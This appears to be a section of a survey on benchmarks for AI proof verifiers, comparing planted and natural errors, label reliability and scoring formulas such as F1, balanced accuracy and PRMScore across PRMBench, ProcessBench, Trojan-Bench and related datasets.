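Planted errors allow a stronger check because the labels don't come from the annotators. Song and colleagues compared people's judgments of PRMBench solutions with the labels GPT-4o produced when it planted the errors. People scored 83.8 out of 100. This score combines performance on wrong and correct steps throughout a solution, so it isn't the percentage of first errors that people found.

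| Type of solution | Human score |
|---|---|
| Redundancy | 80.2 |
| Domain inconsistency | 81.3 |
| Missing condition | 81.6 |
| Circular logic | 81.7 |
| Deception | 82.1 |
| Counterfactual | 84.8 |
| Step contradiction | 85.0 |
| Confident hallucination | 86.1 |
| Multiple solutions, with no error | 96.2 |

Some of the missing 16 points must come from wrong labels, as in the trigonometry solution discussed earlier. Labels for errors planted by other models have similar faults. Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4 plant errors in GSM8K solutions for training. Experts found over 90% of a sample accurate, but GPT-4 sometimes rewrote 8/3 as 2 and 2/3 and labeled the change an error.

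The scores for the eight error types lie within six points of each other. This pattern could come from label noise that affects all types about equally or from readers who were equally careless with all of them. The data can't show which explanation is right, so an expert would have to review the steps on which people and labels disagree and decide each case. Until then, a verifier's score well above 84 is hard to interpret, because it could come from checking the proofs more carefully than these people did or from learning GPT-4o's labelling habits.

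Recchia and colleagues did carry out such a review for Python650, the programming collection in FindTheFlaws. It started with 650 competition problems, each paired with one program. Half the programs were correct solutions written by people. In the other half, GPT-4 had planted a subtle bug, which the researchers confirmed by running the benchmark's tests. They kept only bugs that GPT-4 missed when asked to check the program.

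Two annotators with programming expertise independently judged each program. An annotator who accepted it had to provide four test cases that it passed, and one who rejected it had to provide a test case that it failed. In 618 cases, or 95%, both annotators agreed with the original label. A university lecturer with a doctorate in computer science decided the other 32, in which the annotators disagreed with each other or both contradicted the label. The researchers removed two problems because the program's output depended on the version of the Python interpreter.

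Since the 32 cases include both kinds of dispute, both annotators contradicted the label in at most 5% of cases. That is a good result for bugs that GPT-4 had missed. But the annotators judged only whether the program worked, not which line was at fault. They could also prove a program wrong by finding a failing test case, which protected them from rejecting a good program over a matter of taste. People checking proofs often can't do this. The closest equivalent in a proof is a counterexample, but the conclusion of version B has none because it is true.

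The mathematical part of FindTheFlaws has error locations. Recchia and colleagues took 187 questions with expert solutions from TheoremQA, a collection of university-level problems, and numbered the sentences in each solution. GPT-4 then inserted an error in each solution and labeled its location. The researchers read every altered solution and corrected the label or the error where necessary. They kept only 95 of the 187 questions, because some original solutions were wrong or too brief to verify and some inserted errors were unreasonable. The remaining labels should be more reliable than those in a collection that was only partially audited.

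Recchia and colleagues tried to prevent disputes over the first error in their flawed solutions to science questions. They told their expert writers to include a clear first error that other experts would ideally place at the same step, but that was subtle enough to fool a non-expert. The experts revised 165 of the 198 model-written drafts and accepted the other 33 unchanged. These instructions make the location labels easier to defend, but they exclude mistakes whose location experts would dispute. Such mistakes are common in the olympiad solutions that language models write without being asked to include errors.

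## How is a verifier scored against a known error location?

When the location of an error is known, a tester can ask a verifier to judge whether the proof is wrong, name the first wrong step, and explain the error. The table shows the scores for four possible reports on version A of the worked example, where step 2 claims a factor of 16 instead of 8.

| Verifier's report | Verdict | Location | Reason |
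|---|---|---|---|
| Every step is correct. | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Step 4 is wrong, because 16 and 3 share a factor. | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Step 2 is wrong, because neither even number has to be a multiple of 4. | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Step 2 is wrong, because 1·2·3·4 = 24 is not a multiple of 16. | Right | Right | Right |

A test of verdicts alone gives the last three reports the same score, and a test of locations alone can't separate the last two.

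For MR-GSM8K, Zeng and colleagues score verdicts, error locations and reasons separately, then combine the scores using weights. They noticed that most models accepted or rejected solutions almost blindly, so they score verdicts with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is near 0 for a model that nearly always gives the same verdict. They use plain accuracy for locations and reasons, because a model that keeps giving the same answer will rarely name the right step. Plain accuracy works less well on short solutions whose errors cluster in the first few steps.

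### Combining two accuracies

Zheng and colleagues calculate two accuracies for ProcessBench. The first, *a*, is the share of flawed solutions for which the verifier names exactly the labelled step. The second, *b*, is the share of correct solutions that it accepts. The benchmark's score is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2*ab* / (*a* + *b*)

Balanced accuracy is the ordinary average of the same two numbers, (*a* + *b*) / 2.

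| Verifier | *a* | *b* | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds most errors, with few false alarms | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Equally good at both | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Accepts everything | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Picks at random on four-step proofs | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The harmonic mean is at most twice the smaller accuracy, so a verifier can't make up for missing nearly every error by accepting every correct proof. Under balanced accuracy, by contrast, a verifier that accepts everything scores 0.50 without finding a single error, well above the 0.20 for random picks.

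The choice of formula can reverse a ranking. On ProcessBench's OlympiadBench problems, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct located 31.0% of the errors and accepted 94.1% of the correct solutions, while QwQ-32B-Preview located 61.4% and accepted 54.6%. QwQ has the higher F1 (57.8 compared with 46.7), but Llama has the higher balanced accuracy (62.6 compared with 58.0). Both models date from 2024, so these figures are useful only for comparing the formulas. Neither formula is right for every purpose. Someone who uses a verifier to reward proofs in training may care most about missed errors, while a mathematician who has to read every report may care more about false alarms. Publishing *a* and *b* alongside the combined score lets readers weigh the two kinds of mistake for their own use.

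A verifier's score can also depend on how the tester extracts its answer. Pandit and colleagues either asked the verifier directly for the first error, or asked it to judge every step and took the first step it rejected. The second method tended to improve balanced accuracy, but its effect on the harmonic mean was mixed.

A PRM's answer also depends on the threshold. With the earlier scores for version A (0.99, 0.30, 0.98 and 0.60), lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.25 would make the PRM accept the proof, and raising it to 0.995 would make it reject step 1. For two PRMs, Zheng and colleagues chose the threshold that worked best on the grade-school problems and kept it for the harder ones. When they instead picked the best threshold for each collection, the F1 of Skywork-PRM-7B on OlympiadBench rose from 22.9 to 27.1. They treat the higher figure as an upper bound, since picking the threshold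 this way requires the test's answers.

### Scoring every step

Pandit and colleagues call ProcessBench's F1 "Balanced F1" because it differs from the usual F1. The usual F1 is the harmonic mean of recall, the share of real errors that a verifier reports, and precision, the share of its reports that are real errors. Precision depends on how many correct proofs are in the test. Suppose a verifier rejects 60 of 100 flawed proofs and 10 of 100 correct ones. Its precision is 60/70 and its usual F1 is 0.71. With 900 correct proofs and the same rate of false alarms, precision drops to 60/150 and the usual F1 to 0.48. ProcessBench's F1, applied to these verdicts, is 0.72 in both cases.

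Song and colleagues score verifiers on PRMBench with PRMScore, a weighted sum of two F1 scores, one for identifying wrong steps and the other for identifying correct steps. In version A, if steps 2 and 4 both count as wrong and a verifier rejects only step 2, its F1 is 0.67 for wrong steps and 0.80 for correct ones, so its PRMScore with equal weights is 0.73. The same answer would get full credit on a first-error test.

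Song and colleagues chose the weights to separate models as much as possible, which makes the absolute values hard to interpret. Most steps in PRMBench are correct, so a verifier can get a fairly good F1 for correct steps by accepting nearly everything. For a typical solution, with 2.1 wrong steps out of 13.4, accepting every step gives an F1 of 0 for wrong steps and about 0.91 for correct ones, which average to about 0.46 with equal weights. The last column below applies ProcessBench's formula to the step accuracies that Song and colleagues report.

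| Model | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected | PRMScore | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 95.0% | 13.0% | 54.2 | 22.9 |
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 21.2% | 60.0 | 34.7 |
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 58.2% | 66.8 | 68.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 89.0% | 49.8% | 68.8 | 63.9 |

Gemini leads on PRMScore, but GPT-4o rejects more of the wrong steps and leads on the harmonic mean. RLHFlow misses 87% of the wrong steps, yet its PRMScore of 54.2 looks only mediocre.

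### The same proof with and without the error

If the flawed and correct proofs in a test come from different sources, a verifier can tell them apart without finding any errors. In ProcessBench, for example, flawed solutions to Omni-MATH problems have 8.6 steps on average and correct ones have 7.4, so a verifier that was more likely to reject long solutions would do slightly better than chance.

A paired design prevents this. The tester gives the verifier the same proof in two separate sessions, once with the planted error and once without. The verifier passes only if it accepts the original and names the faulty step in the altered version. Both versions have the same topic, difficulty, notation and writing style, and nearly the same length if the edit is small. If a verifier rejects both versions of the four-step proof because of the terse style, it fails the pair, even though a test with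 only flawed proofs would count its rejection of the altered version as a success.

The share of pairs passed also depends on whether a verifier's false alarms fall on the same proofs as its missed errors, which separate accuracies don't measure. A verifier with *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.9 passes 60% of pairs if all its false alarms do, and 50% if none do. A verifier that accepts every proof passes no pairs.

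Song and colleagues also calculated how similar each model's step accuracy was on fully correct solutions and on their altered versions, with 100 meaning no difference. RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B scored 95.0 and ReasonEval-7B scored 91.6, compared with a reference value of 79.4. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that these models have trouble distinguishing right steps from wrong ones. The low accuracies on wrong steps support that reading, but the similarity score alone doesn't, because a perfect verifier would also score 100, an ambiguity that counting passed pairs avoids.

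Pairing a flawed proof with its original can't remove giveaways in the edit itself, such as the word "Incorrectly" in PRMBench's sample of a step contradiction. The original also has to be correct, or a verifier that rightly rejects both versions will fail. A proof with a natural error has no correct version to pair with unless someone repairs it, which may be hard if the whole approach is wrong.

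### How wrong labels limit the score

Suppose 8% of the flawed items have the wrong location, which is roughly the share of edits that failed PRMBench's audit for any reason. A perfect verifier would identify the true first error every time, so it would be marked wrong on each of those items. Its *a* would be 0.92, and with *b* = 1 its F1 would be 1.84 / 1.92, or about 0.96. A verifier could score 0.98 only by reproducing some of the wrong labels.

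Label errors also lower the scores of weaker verifiers. If a verifier finds 60% of true first errors and never matches a wrong label, its measured *a* is about 0.55. With *b* = 0.9, its F1 drops from 0.72 to 0.68. A drop this small matters little when comparing a good verifier with a poor one, but when two verifiers both score above 0.9, label errors can determine which ranks higher.

Labels on supposedly correct proofs can also be wrong. If annotators missed a real error in 10% of these proofs, a perfect verifier would report those errors, each report would count as a false alarm, and its *b* would be 0.90. Together with the 8% of wrong locations, this would lower its F1 to 0.91.

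*Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) examined cases where a verifier had rejected a proof that the dataset labelled correct. For GPT-5 mini and stronger models, most of these rejections were based on real, critical errors that the annotators had missed. Smaller models produced many unwarranted rejections. In some cases the proof skipped steps, and the verdict depended on how much detail the reader expected.

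Kong and colleagues got nearly the opposite result. They checked GPT-5.5's 95 rejections of proofs that experts had accepted and found that 94 were too strict. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different proofs, annotators and prompts. But together they show that a false alarm rate can't be interpreted until someone has read a sample of the alarms. A disagreement is more likely to be the verifier's mistake if the experts checked the proofs carefully.

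### Near misses and multiple errors

Exact matching gives no credit for an answer that is one step off, even if the verifier has found the right flaw. But an answer that is one step off can also be a false objection, as when a verifier flags step 3 of version A.

Accepting answers within one step of the error would make guessing much easier on short proofs. If the error is at step 2 of four, a random guess has a 25% chance of being exactly right and a 75% chance of being within one step. Keeping the exact score and reporting the distances separately is more informative.

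In *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) measured how early or late models placed errors in solutions to grade-school problems. They subtracted the labelled step from the predicted one and divided by the number of steps. In version A, which has four steps, naming step 4 instead of step 2 would give (4 − 2) / 4, or +0.5. Models tended to name a step much later than the labelled one when a solution misunderstood the question, and slightly too early when a quantity was missing or superfluous. Calculation errors showed no such pattern. A model that is consistently late on misunderstandings may be detecting their consequences instead of their source, which average accuracy would not show.

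Their test set contained only flawed solutions, so it measures *a* but not false alarms. The score also depends on whether the verifier is given a reference solution. GPT-4o located the error in 54.5% of solutions without a reference and 63.6% with one, while random choice got 18.3%. Qwen2.5-72B-Math, a model tuned for solving problems, fell from 45.0% to 30.4% with the reference. Scores with and without a reference therefore aren't comparable.

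When a proof contains several errors, the tester must decide how to score reports beyond the first. Kong and colleagues score the first fatal error and ignore everything after it, so reporting later errors, real or imaginary, doesn't change a verifier's score. Recoverable errors count only if they come before the first fatal one. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* instead reports precision and recall over all the steps of Hard2Verify, which gives credit for every wrong step found. But errors that carry forward can then dominate the score. If one false lemma spoils ten later steps, a verifier that rejects the lemma and everything after it gets eleven hits for finding one error.

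*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), which describes how to train a model for olympiad problems, uses a different rule for judging critiques when preparing training data. Once a critique has called a step incorrect, it may describe conclusions that depend on that step only as "not rigorously demonstrated", not as wrong. This prevents critics from counting one mistake several times. The rule is too strict for version A, where the result of step 4 is false, because a critique that correctly called it false would break the rule.

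### Matching an explanation to the label

To score an explanation, someone has to decide whether it describes the same error as the label. The wording will differ even when both are right. For version A, "24 is a counterexample to step 2" and "the argument gives only one factor of 2 and one of 4" identify the same error.

A language model can do this matching because it has the answer key and doesn't need to find the error itself. An early trial on the blog Lemmata used a proof by o3-mini-high that applied an argument valid for exponents of 3 or more to an exponent of 2. When o3-mini-high graded the proof, it gave full marks all four times. But when it graded critiques by comparing them with an expert's, it gave a correct critique an average of 3.75 out of 4 and its own incorrect critique 1 out of 4 every time. A single proof with one obvious flaw is an easy case, so the trial shows only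 that matching can be easier than finding the error.

Kong and colleagues' test requires both the step and the reason to match, but the verifier doesn't have to call the error fatal. The third report in the first table would fail because its reason doesn't match. The matching model relies on the expert's comment, so a correct explanation may also fail if the comment is vague or mistaken.

### Prompts tuned to find errors

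A verifier can find more errors by rejecting more proofs. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) measured the downside of this in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* They compared GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with four smaller open models on three datasets of model-written proofs for olympiad-level problems: IMO-GradingBench, ProofArena and ProofBench. Human experts had judged every proof. Where grades ran from 0 to 7, only a 7 counted as correct.

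Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro at its low reasoning setting. On average, the smaller models' rate of missed errors was 13.3 percentage points higher, while false alarm rates differed by only 1.1 points. The smaller models sometimes repeated the flawed reasoning and approved it, and sometimes supplied a missing argument themselves and accepted the proof as if its author had included it.

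The datasets had no error locations, so Naik and colleagues had GPT-5 Mini mark the errors in 140 flawed proofs, using reference solutions and grading rubrics. They inspected only 15 of these annotations. They then used Claude Code to search for prompts that would help GPT-OSS-120B find the marked errors. The search produced 12 prompts. One is an instruction to assume a proof is wrong until convinced otherwise, and another is an instruction to repair the proof and reject it if it needs repairs.

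GPT-OSS-120B found 137 of the 140 errors with at least one prompt, but it had 12 attempts at each proof and the search had used the same proofs, which makes the result less impressive. With the best single prompt, it found 108. The smaller GPT-OSS-20B, given the same prompts, reported errors in 137 proofs, but only 85.4% of those reports (about 117) matched GPT-5 Mini's annotations.

The prompts also rejected many correct proofs, with individual false alarm rates as high as 37.3% on the full IMO-GradingBench of 1,000 proofs. Rejecting a proof whenever any of the 12 prompts flagged it would give a rate at least that high.

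Naik and colleagues therefore ran a second search, this time for balanced accuracy. The resulting ensemble makes 12 calls to the model, five with a general grading prompt and one with each of seven specialised prompts. It accepts a proof if at least eight calls do. With GPT-OSS-120B on IMO-GradingBench, it missed 14% of the flawed proofs and rejected 14% of the correct ones, for a balanced accuracy of 86%. GPT-5.2 at its high setting missed only 5% of the flawed proofs. At least 200 of the 1,000 proofs were also used to develop the prompts, so the ensemble's results may overstate its accuracy.

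The gains extended beyond that dataset and model. On ProofBench, Qwen3.5-35B improved from 75.5% to 85.2%, a gain of 9.7 points, which is slightly more than the maximum of 9.1 reported in the paper's summary. Using different prompts worked better than repeating the best single prompt 12 times or merging all the prompts into one. The ensemble is scored only on its verdicts, so it isn't known how often the calls that rejected a proof agreed on where it failed.

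Naik and colleagues also ran each verifier three times on every proof. On ProofBench, Qwen3.5-35B gave the same verdict all three times for 76.8% of proofs with its best single prompt and 92.0% with the ensemble. In a paired test, a tester who runs the verifier only once on each version could mistake this variation between runs for a response to the planted error, so both versions need several runs.

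## Do planted errors resemble the mistakes models make?

Planted errors occur at roughly the same places in a solution as errors models make on their own, as far as published figures show. The two differ more in type, because planting an error usually damages one part of a sound argument, while a model's own flawed proof often has no sound argument to begin with. They can also differ in wording and in how later steps use the mistake. Most of the evidence is indirect, since few researchers have compared planted and natural errors on the same problems.

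### Types of error

Ospanov and colleagues counted the types of error in the human-made part of Trojan-Bench. The 48 solutions in that part have 77 labels, six of which are "None", presumably for solutions the researchers planted no errors in. If so, the other 42 solutions contain 71 errors, or about 1.7 each.

The largest category, the logical gap, is broad and includes many unjustified claims. A misapplied theorem is either the wrong theorem or one whose assumptions don't hold. Conceptual errors are wrong constructions or misreadings of the problem. Computational slips are minor. An incomplete justification is technically correct but leaves some conditions or steps unexplained.

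For natural errors, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test*, had ten models attempt 200 proof problems, from junior high school to undergraduate level. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the proofs and assigned each failure to one or more of ten types. Four types dominated:

- logic violations, where a step breaks a rule of logic or algebra
- hidden assumptions, such as using a theorem without establishing its conditions
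- vague arguments, which rely on intuition or the word "obvious"
- incomplete proofs, which leave out an essential part

The pattern was similar across models and levels of difficulty.

*ComBench* (2026) covers harder problems and newer models. It assigns one main reason for failure to each of 2,945 attempts at olympiad-level combinatorics proofs that did not earn full credit. Even GPT-5.5 missed full credit in 174 of 400 attempts. The most common reason is a missing core mechanism, which apparently means the central idea that makes the proof work.

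The table pairs Trojan-Bench's categories with the closest ones in the other two classifications. The pairings are approximate. Percentages are shares of all labels, including the 8% in Trojan-Bench marked "None" and the 11% in *ComBench* for format problems or unscored answers.

| Planted in Trojan-Bench | Closest types in Guo and colleagues | Closest reasons in *ComBench* |
|---|---|---|
| Logical gap (35%) | Vague argument, incomplete proof, logic violation | Missing core mechanism (41%), unjustified leap (5%) |
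| Misapplied theorem (23%) | Hidden assumption | False lemma (10%) |
| Conceptual error (16%) | Proof of a weaker claim, invalid construction | Wrong mathematical target (20%) |
| Computational slip (10%) | Logic violation | No close match |
| Incomplete justification (8%) | Vague argument, incomplete proof | Incomplete case analysis (4%), unjustified leap (5%) |

Trojan-Bench has no separate category for several types of natural error. Guo and colleagues list circular reasoning, conclusions drawn from a few special cases, neglected boundary cases and incomplete case analyses. *ComBench* adds faulty induction (7%). Some of these may be among Trojan-Bench's logical gaps, but the counts don't show how many.

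The percentages also measure different things. Trojan-Bench labels each planted error, while *ComBench* gives one reason per failed proof. If a proof lacks its central idea and also contains an arithmetic slip, *ComBench* presumably counts only the missing idea, so it probably undercounts small errors in models' proofs. The subject also affects the percentages, since combinatorics proofs tend to involve less algebra than other olympiad proofs.

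The error types that Guo and colleagues report depend heavily on Gemini's classifications. People checked only whether a sample of proofs should pass or fail, not whether Gemini had chosen the right type. Gemini also graded very strictly. It sometimes marked a proof incomplete for using an unfamiliar theorem, even when the proof applied the theorem correctly, so the category of incomplete proofs is probably too large.

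The comparison would be better if experts counted each type of error in models' proofs of the Trojan-Bench problems. Petrov and colleagues analysed models' attempts at the same olympiad in *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), but Guo and colleagues object that the analysis used only four broad causes of error and six samples. For ProcessBench, experts found the first error in over 2,000 flawed solutions, which could have supplied a much larger count. But Zheng and colleagues considered reliable categorisation intractable, so they did not ask the experts for the type of each error.

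#### Damaged arguments and missing ones

Despite these problems, the classifications suggest that models' own mistakes are more often faults in the plan of the whole proof than planted errors are. In ComBench, 61% of failures are faults of this kind, either a missing core mechanism or a wrong target. In Trojan-Bench, only the conceptual errors, 16% of the labels, clearly belong in this group.

The way planters work makes such a difference likely. They begin with a proof whose plan succeeds, and most of that plan survives the edit. A model that never found a working plan produces something else. It might try to prove that 24 divides the product of four consecutive integers like this:

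1. The first three products are 24, 120 and 360, which are all multiples of 24.
2. Each product equals the previous one multiplied by (*n* + 4)/*n*, where *n* is the first integer of the previous four.
3. The pattern therefore continues, and 24 divides every product.

Steps 1 and 2 are true, but step 3 doesn't follow, because multiplying by a fraction can remove a factor. No small edit to the original four-step proof would produce this argument, which has no factor of 8, no factor of 3 and no step that combines them. To find the flaw, a verifier has to notice that the argument gives no reason for the claim, rather than look for a damaged part of the usual proof.

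Planted errors resemble natural ones more closely when the flaw is local. *Can LLMs Prove Robotic Path Planning Optimality?* (2026) examined models' proofs about robot route-planning algorithms. The most common error was an unsupported inference, in which the stated reason doesn't establish the conclusion. Many of the logical gaps planted in Trojan-Bench fit that description.

The same study suggests that a model's mix of errors changes with the prompt. General instructions to reason step by step reduced logical errors somewhat but increased hallucinations (invented claims). Giving the models lemmas that human researchers had chosen for the task sharply reduced both. Planted errors that match a model's mistakes under one prompt could therefore be a poor match under another.

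#### An early check on word problems

*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (Yee, Li and colleagues, 2024) is one of the few direct comparisons of planted errors with models' own mistakes, though it is now mainly of historical interest. The researchers planted wrong numbers in correct solutions to arithmetic word problems to see whether models would recover from them, then checked whether GPT-4 made similar mistakes on its own.

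They labelled 200 of its faulty solutions by hand. After they removed those with ambiguous questions, wrong reference answers or correct but badly formatted answers, 74 real failures remained. Only seven (9%) contained the kind of error they had planted, a calculation error that the solution then carried forward. Six more were attempts to skip intermediate reasoning, which resembled one way models recovered from planted errors.

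Yee and colleagues call this preliminary evidence that their planted errors also occur naturally, and the seven cases support that claim. But more than 90% of the natural failures didn't contain the planted kind of error, so the planted errors are unrepresentative of the failures as a whole, even though models sometimes make them.

### Position in the proof

Planted errors seem at first to come much later than natural ones. The table counts steps from 1, although ProcessBench counts from 0.

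| Collection | Errors | Average steps | Where errors occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRMBench | Planted | 13.4 | First wrong step at 7.8 on average |
| ProcessBench, GSM8K | Natural | 5.3 | Many first errors in steps 1 to 4 |
| ProcessBench, MATH | Natural | 6.8 | Many first errors in steps 1 to 4 |
| ProcessBench, OlympiadBench | Natural | 8.9 | Many first errors in steps 2 to 6 |
| ProcessBench, Omni-MATH | Natural | 8.6 | Many first errors in steps 2 to 6 |
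| Hard2Verify | Natural | 9.3 | Wrong steps most common in the middle |

Most of this difference may come from the size of the steps. PRMBench and the MATH part of ProcessBench use problems from the same collection, but PRMBench solutions have about twice as many steps. If they were rescaled to 6.8 steps, their average first error would be near step 4, at the late end of the range where many natural errors in MATH solutions begin. Planted errors may therefore still come slightly later. But this comparison is rough, because the solutions come from different models and PRMBench used only problems that a model had already solved correctly.

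*Can LLMs Prove Robotic Path Planning Optimality?* reports the first error's position as a percentage of the proof's length, which is easier to compare than a step number. In PRMBench, the first error comes 58% of the way through on average. This average varies by error type, from about 48% for circular logic and 49% for missing conditions to 80% for confident hallucinations. A different mix of types would therefore change the overall average even if GPT-4o planted each type the same way.

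Natural first errors should come somewhat earlier than planted ones for a statistical reason. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of making a mistake at each of ten steps. Among solutions with at least one mistake, the first is at step 3.8 on average, because later mistakes don't count. An error planted at a random step is at step 5.5 on average. Natural and planted errors would therefore differ in position even if they were the same kinds of mistakes.

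Pandit and colleagues report that errors in Hard2Verify tend to appear in the middle of solutions, but their figure can't be compared directly with the others. They count every incorrect step, including those that carry an earlier error forward, so the first errors must come earlier than the count suggests. The count is also lower near the end because fewer solutions have a twelfth step than a fifth.

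### What happens after the error

Natural errors seem to affect a much larger share of steps than planted ones. In PRMBench, where the errors are planted, an average of 2.1 of 13.4 steps are wrong, or 16%. In Hard2Verify, where they are natural, 42% of all steps are wrong, even when solutions with no errors are included. But Hard2Verify counts steps that carry forward an earlier error, while PRMBench relies on GPT-4o's own list of wrong steps. The same false lemma could therefore count as one wrong step in PRMBench and six in Hard2Verify.

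Counting separate mistakes gives a much smaller difference. The refereed AI proofs described in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* had 24 distinct errors in 16 proofs, or 1.5 per proof, close to the estimated 1.7 for Trojan-Bench. Both sets are small, and olympiad solutions differ from research proofs, but these figures give no reason to think that proofs with planted errors contain far too many or too few.

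Whether later steps build on a mistake may matter more than the number of mistakes. A model writes each step of a proof based on the earlier ones, so it usually builds on its own mistake. If someone plants an error by editing one line of a finished proof, the later lines still rely on the original line, so a verifier may notice the mismatch without doing the mathematics.

#### Evidence from planted numbers

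An experiment by Yee and colleagues shows how much such a mismatch can help. They changed a number in a correct solution, usually by 1, 2 or 3, deleted everything after the change and had GPT-4 continue from there. They counted the model as having recovered if it still reached the correct final answer, and checked by hand that following the wrong number would have led to a wrong one.

They planted three kinds of error, which differed in how much the earlier text revealed. The ranges cover four collections of word problems.

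| Planted error | What the earlier text contains | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Copying error | The correct number | 95–99% |
| Calculation error | The numbers needed to recalculate it | 74–79% |
| Propagated calculation error | The wrong number, already used once | 26–54% |

GPT-4 nearly always recovered when the wrong number contradicted an earlier one. It recovered much less often when the error had already spread, the case of the three that is closest to a natural carried-forward error. In one published example, Carmen has $100, Samantha has $25 more, and Daisy has $50 more than Samantha. The altered solution gives Samantha $123 and therefore Daisy $173. When GPT-4 added the amounts, it corrected Samantha's to $125 without saying so but kept Daisy's at $173, so it got $398 instead of $400.

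The size of the error also mattered. In a separate comparison of calculation errors, GPT-4 recovered from 73–79% of errors that added 1 to the correct number and 94–100% of errors that added 101. Making a planted error larger can therefore make it much easier to notice, even if its type and position stay the same.

These results come from a model continuing a solution rather than a verifier judging one. GPT-4 could recover without reporting an error, or notice one and still get the wrong answer. The model and the problems are also far below current standards. Still, the experiment shows that the same wrong number can be easy or hard to recover from, depending on the text around it.

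PRMBench gives mixed evidence on verifiers. The seven open language models that Song and colleagues prompted as critics scored higher on step contradictions (61.2 on average) than on any other type of error. They scored only 51.2 on missing conditions, where the solution need not contain conflicting statements. But the specialised PRMs scored lower on step contradictions (58.1) than on statements that contradict established facts (61.5). Comparing steps may help critic models, which can reread the whole solution, more than it helps PRMs, which have learned to score steps.

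Planters can reduce such mismatches by rewriting the later steps, as GPT-4o did in the gelato problem. But the more they change, the more they risk adding a second, unrecorded error, and the less the altered solution resembles the original, its counterpart in a paired test.

### Which errors planters choose

Whoever plants and labels an error has to know that it is an error. The errors a model makes naturally are mostly ones it failed to recognise while writing, or at least failed to correct. If the same model plants errors, it may leave out the mistakes it finds hardest to recognise.

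The TROJAN pipeline could strengthen this bias, because Claude Opus 4.6 both plants the errors and checks them. Claude would find it hard to deliberately plant a mistake it can't recognise, and such a mistake would be unlikely to end up in an approved solution. A stronger verifier might find these mistakes, but the benchmark would contain few of them.

People who plant errors also tend to choose ones they can recognise. Ospanov and colleagues write that they used logical gaps most because these are "easier to control and spot right away". Logical gaps are therefore common in Trojan-Bench because they were convenient to plant, and the similarity between their share and that of unjustified claims in models' proofs may be a coincidence.

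Benchmark builders can counter this bias by keeping only planted errors that a model misses, as Recchia and colleagues did with the bugs in FindTheFlaws. This removes the easy cases, although GPT-4 still had to generate each bug.

#### Planting an omission

Experience with Trojan-Bench suggests that an omission is easier to plant than a false statement, even though it leaves nothing false in the remaining text. Someone with a reference solution and a marking scheme can delete the reason for a step and know which marks the solution should lose.

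It is difficult to make an omission count as an error and to decide where to record it. Many readers would accept version C of the worked example, even though it omits the reason for the factor of 8. If a proof misses a case, the benchmark needs a rule like Hard2Verify's for which step to mark. A false statement like "the product is a multiple of 16" avoids both problems.

A planted omission also tends to leave evidence of what is missing. Version C still includes the exact factor that the proof needs, and step 4 uses it correctly, so a verifier has to supply only one short reason for it. A model that doesn't know how to get a factor of 8 may write several true but irrelevant steps, then state the conclusion. A verifier of that proof must first work out that an essential part is missing.

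### Realism and control

Pandit and colleagues doubt that planted errors resemble natural ones. They also object to the text surrounding the planted errors, because human-written and model-written solutions can differ in style and substance.

Their objection to the text applies more to some planted sets than others. Trojan-Bench starts from reference solutions, which may not read like a language model's answers, and Ospanov and colleagues describe the flaws they want as "human-like". PRMBench starts from solutions in PRM800K, most of which a model wrote, so the original prose is closer to what a verifier would see. But GPT-4o then rewrote parts of it, so the result may mix two models' styles.

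Ospanov and colleagues defend planting errors because it lets them control the errors' type and severity. If a verifier does badly on model-written proofs, its developers may not be able to tell which types of mistake it misses, because some types are rare and others occur together. Song and colleagues similarly argue that controlling the style of the solutions keeps their difficulty consistent.

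Planting errors makes it easier to collect many examples of a rare type of error. In *ComBench*, incomplete case analysis is the primary reason for failure in only 114 of 2,945 failed attempts. At that rate, a benchmark maker who wanted 100 such proofs would have to classify about 2,600 failures. PRMBench has at least 750 solutions for each of its eight types of planted error, though some of the labels are wrong.

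A benchmark's overall score depends on its mix of error types, so control over the types doesn't make the score realistic. Suppose a verifier catches 80% of local errors but only 40% of faults in the overall plan. In Trojan-Bench, 17% of the planted errors are conceptual. If faults in the plan have that share, the verifier catches 73% of all errors. If their share is 69%, as in *ComBench* without the format problems and unscored answers, it catches 53%. The 80% and 40% are invented, and faults in the plan might be easier for a real verifier to catch, so the example shows only that the mix of types can change the same verifier's score by 20 points.

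A planted benchmark that reports results by error type partly solves this problem, because users can weight the types to match the errors they expect. Choosing the weights requires a reliable count of natural errors in the same categories, which existing classifications don't provide. Weighting also can't account for types that nobody planted. And planted conceptual errors may be easier to find than natural ones, so giving them more weight wouldn't necessarily make the score more accurate.

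### Telling planted errors from natural ones

No published study appears to have directly tested whether people, or a trained classifier, can tell planted errors from natural ones in mathematical proofs. The closest result is for multiplication, where *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) reports that planted errors reproduced 95% to 99% of the models' own errors. A proof can go wrong in far more ways than a multiplication, so a similar match would be much harder to achieve for proofs.

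PRMBench's volunteers judged whether somebody might plausibly write each altered solution, which is a weaker test. It can exclude absurd errors, but it can't show that the rest are typical of models. For example, a student might confuse a sum of sines with a product of sines even if current models rarely do.

The test would be informative only if the planted and natural errors appeared in similar proofs. If the planted errors were in textbook proofs and the natural ones in model-written proofs, a classifier could tell them apart by style alone. A fairer version would take one model's correct and flawed proofs of the same problems, plant errors in the correct ones, and divide both sets into steps in the same way. It would also exclude solutions containing words like "Incorrectly", because the classifier could rely on those words.

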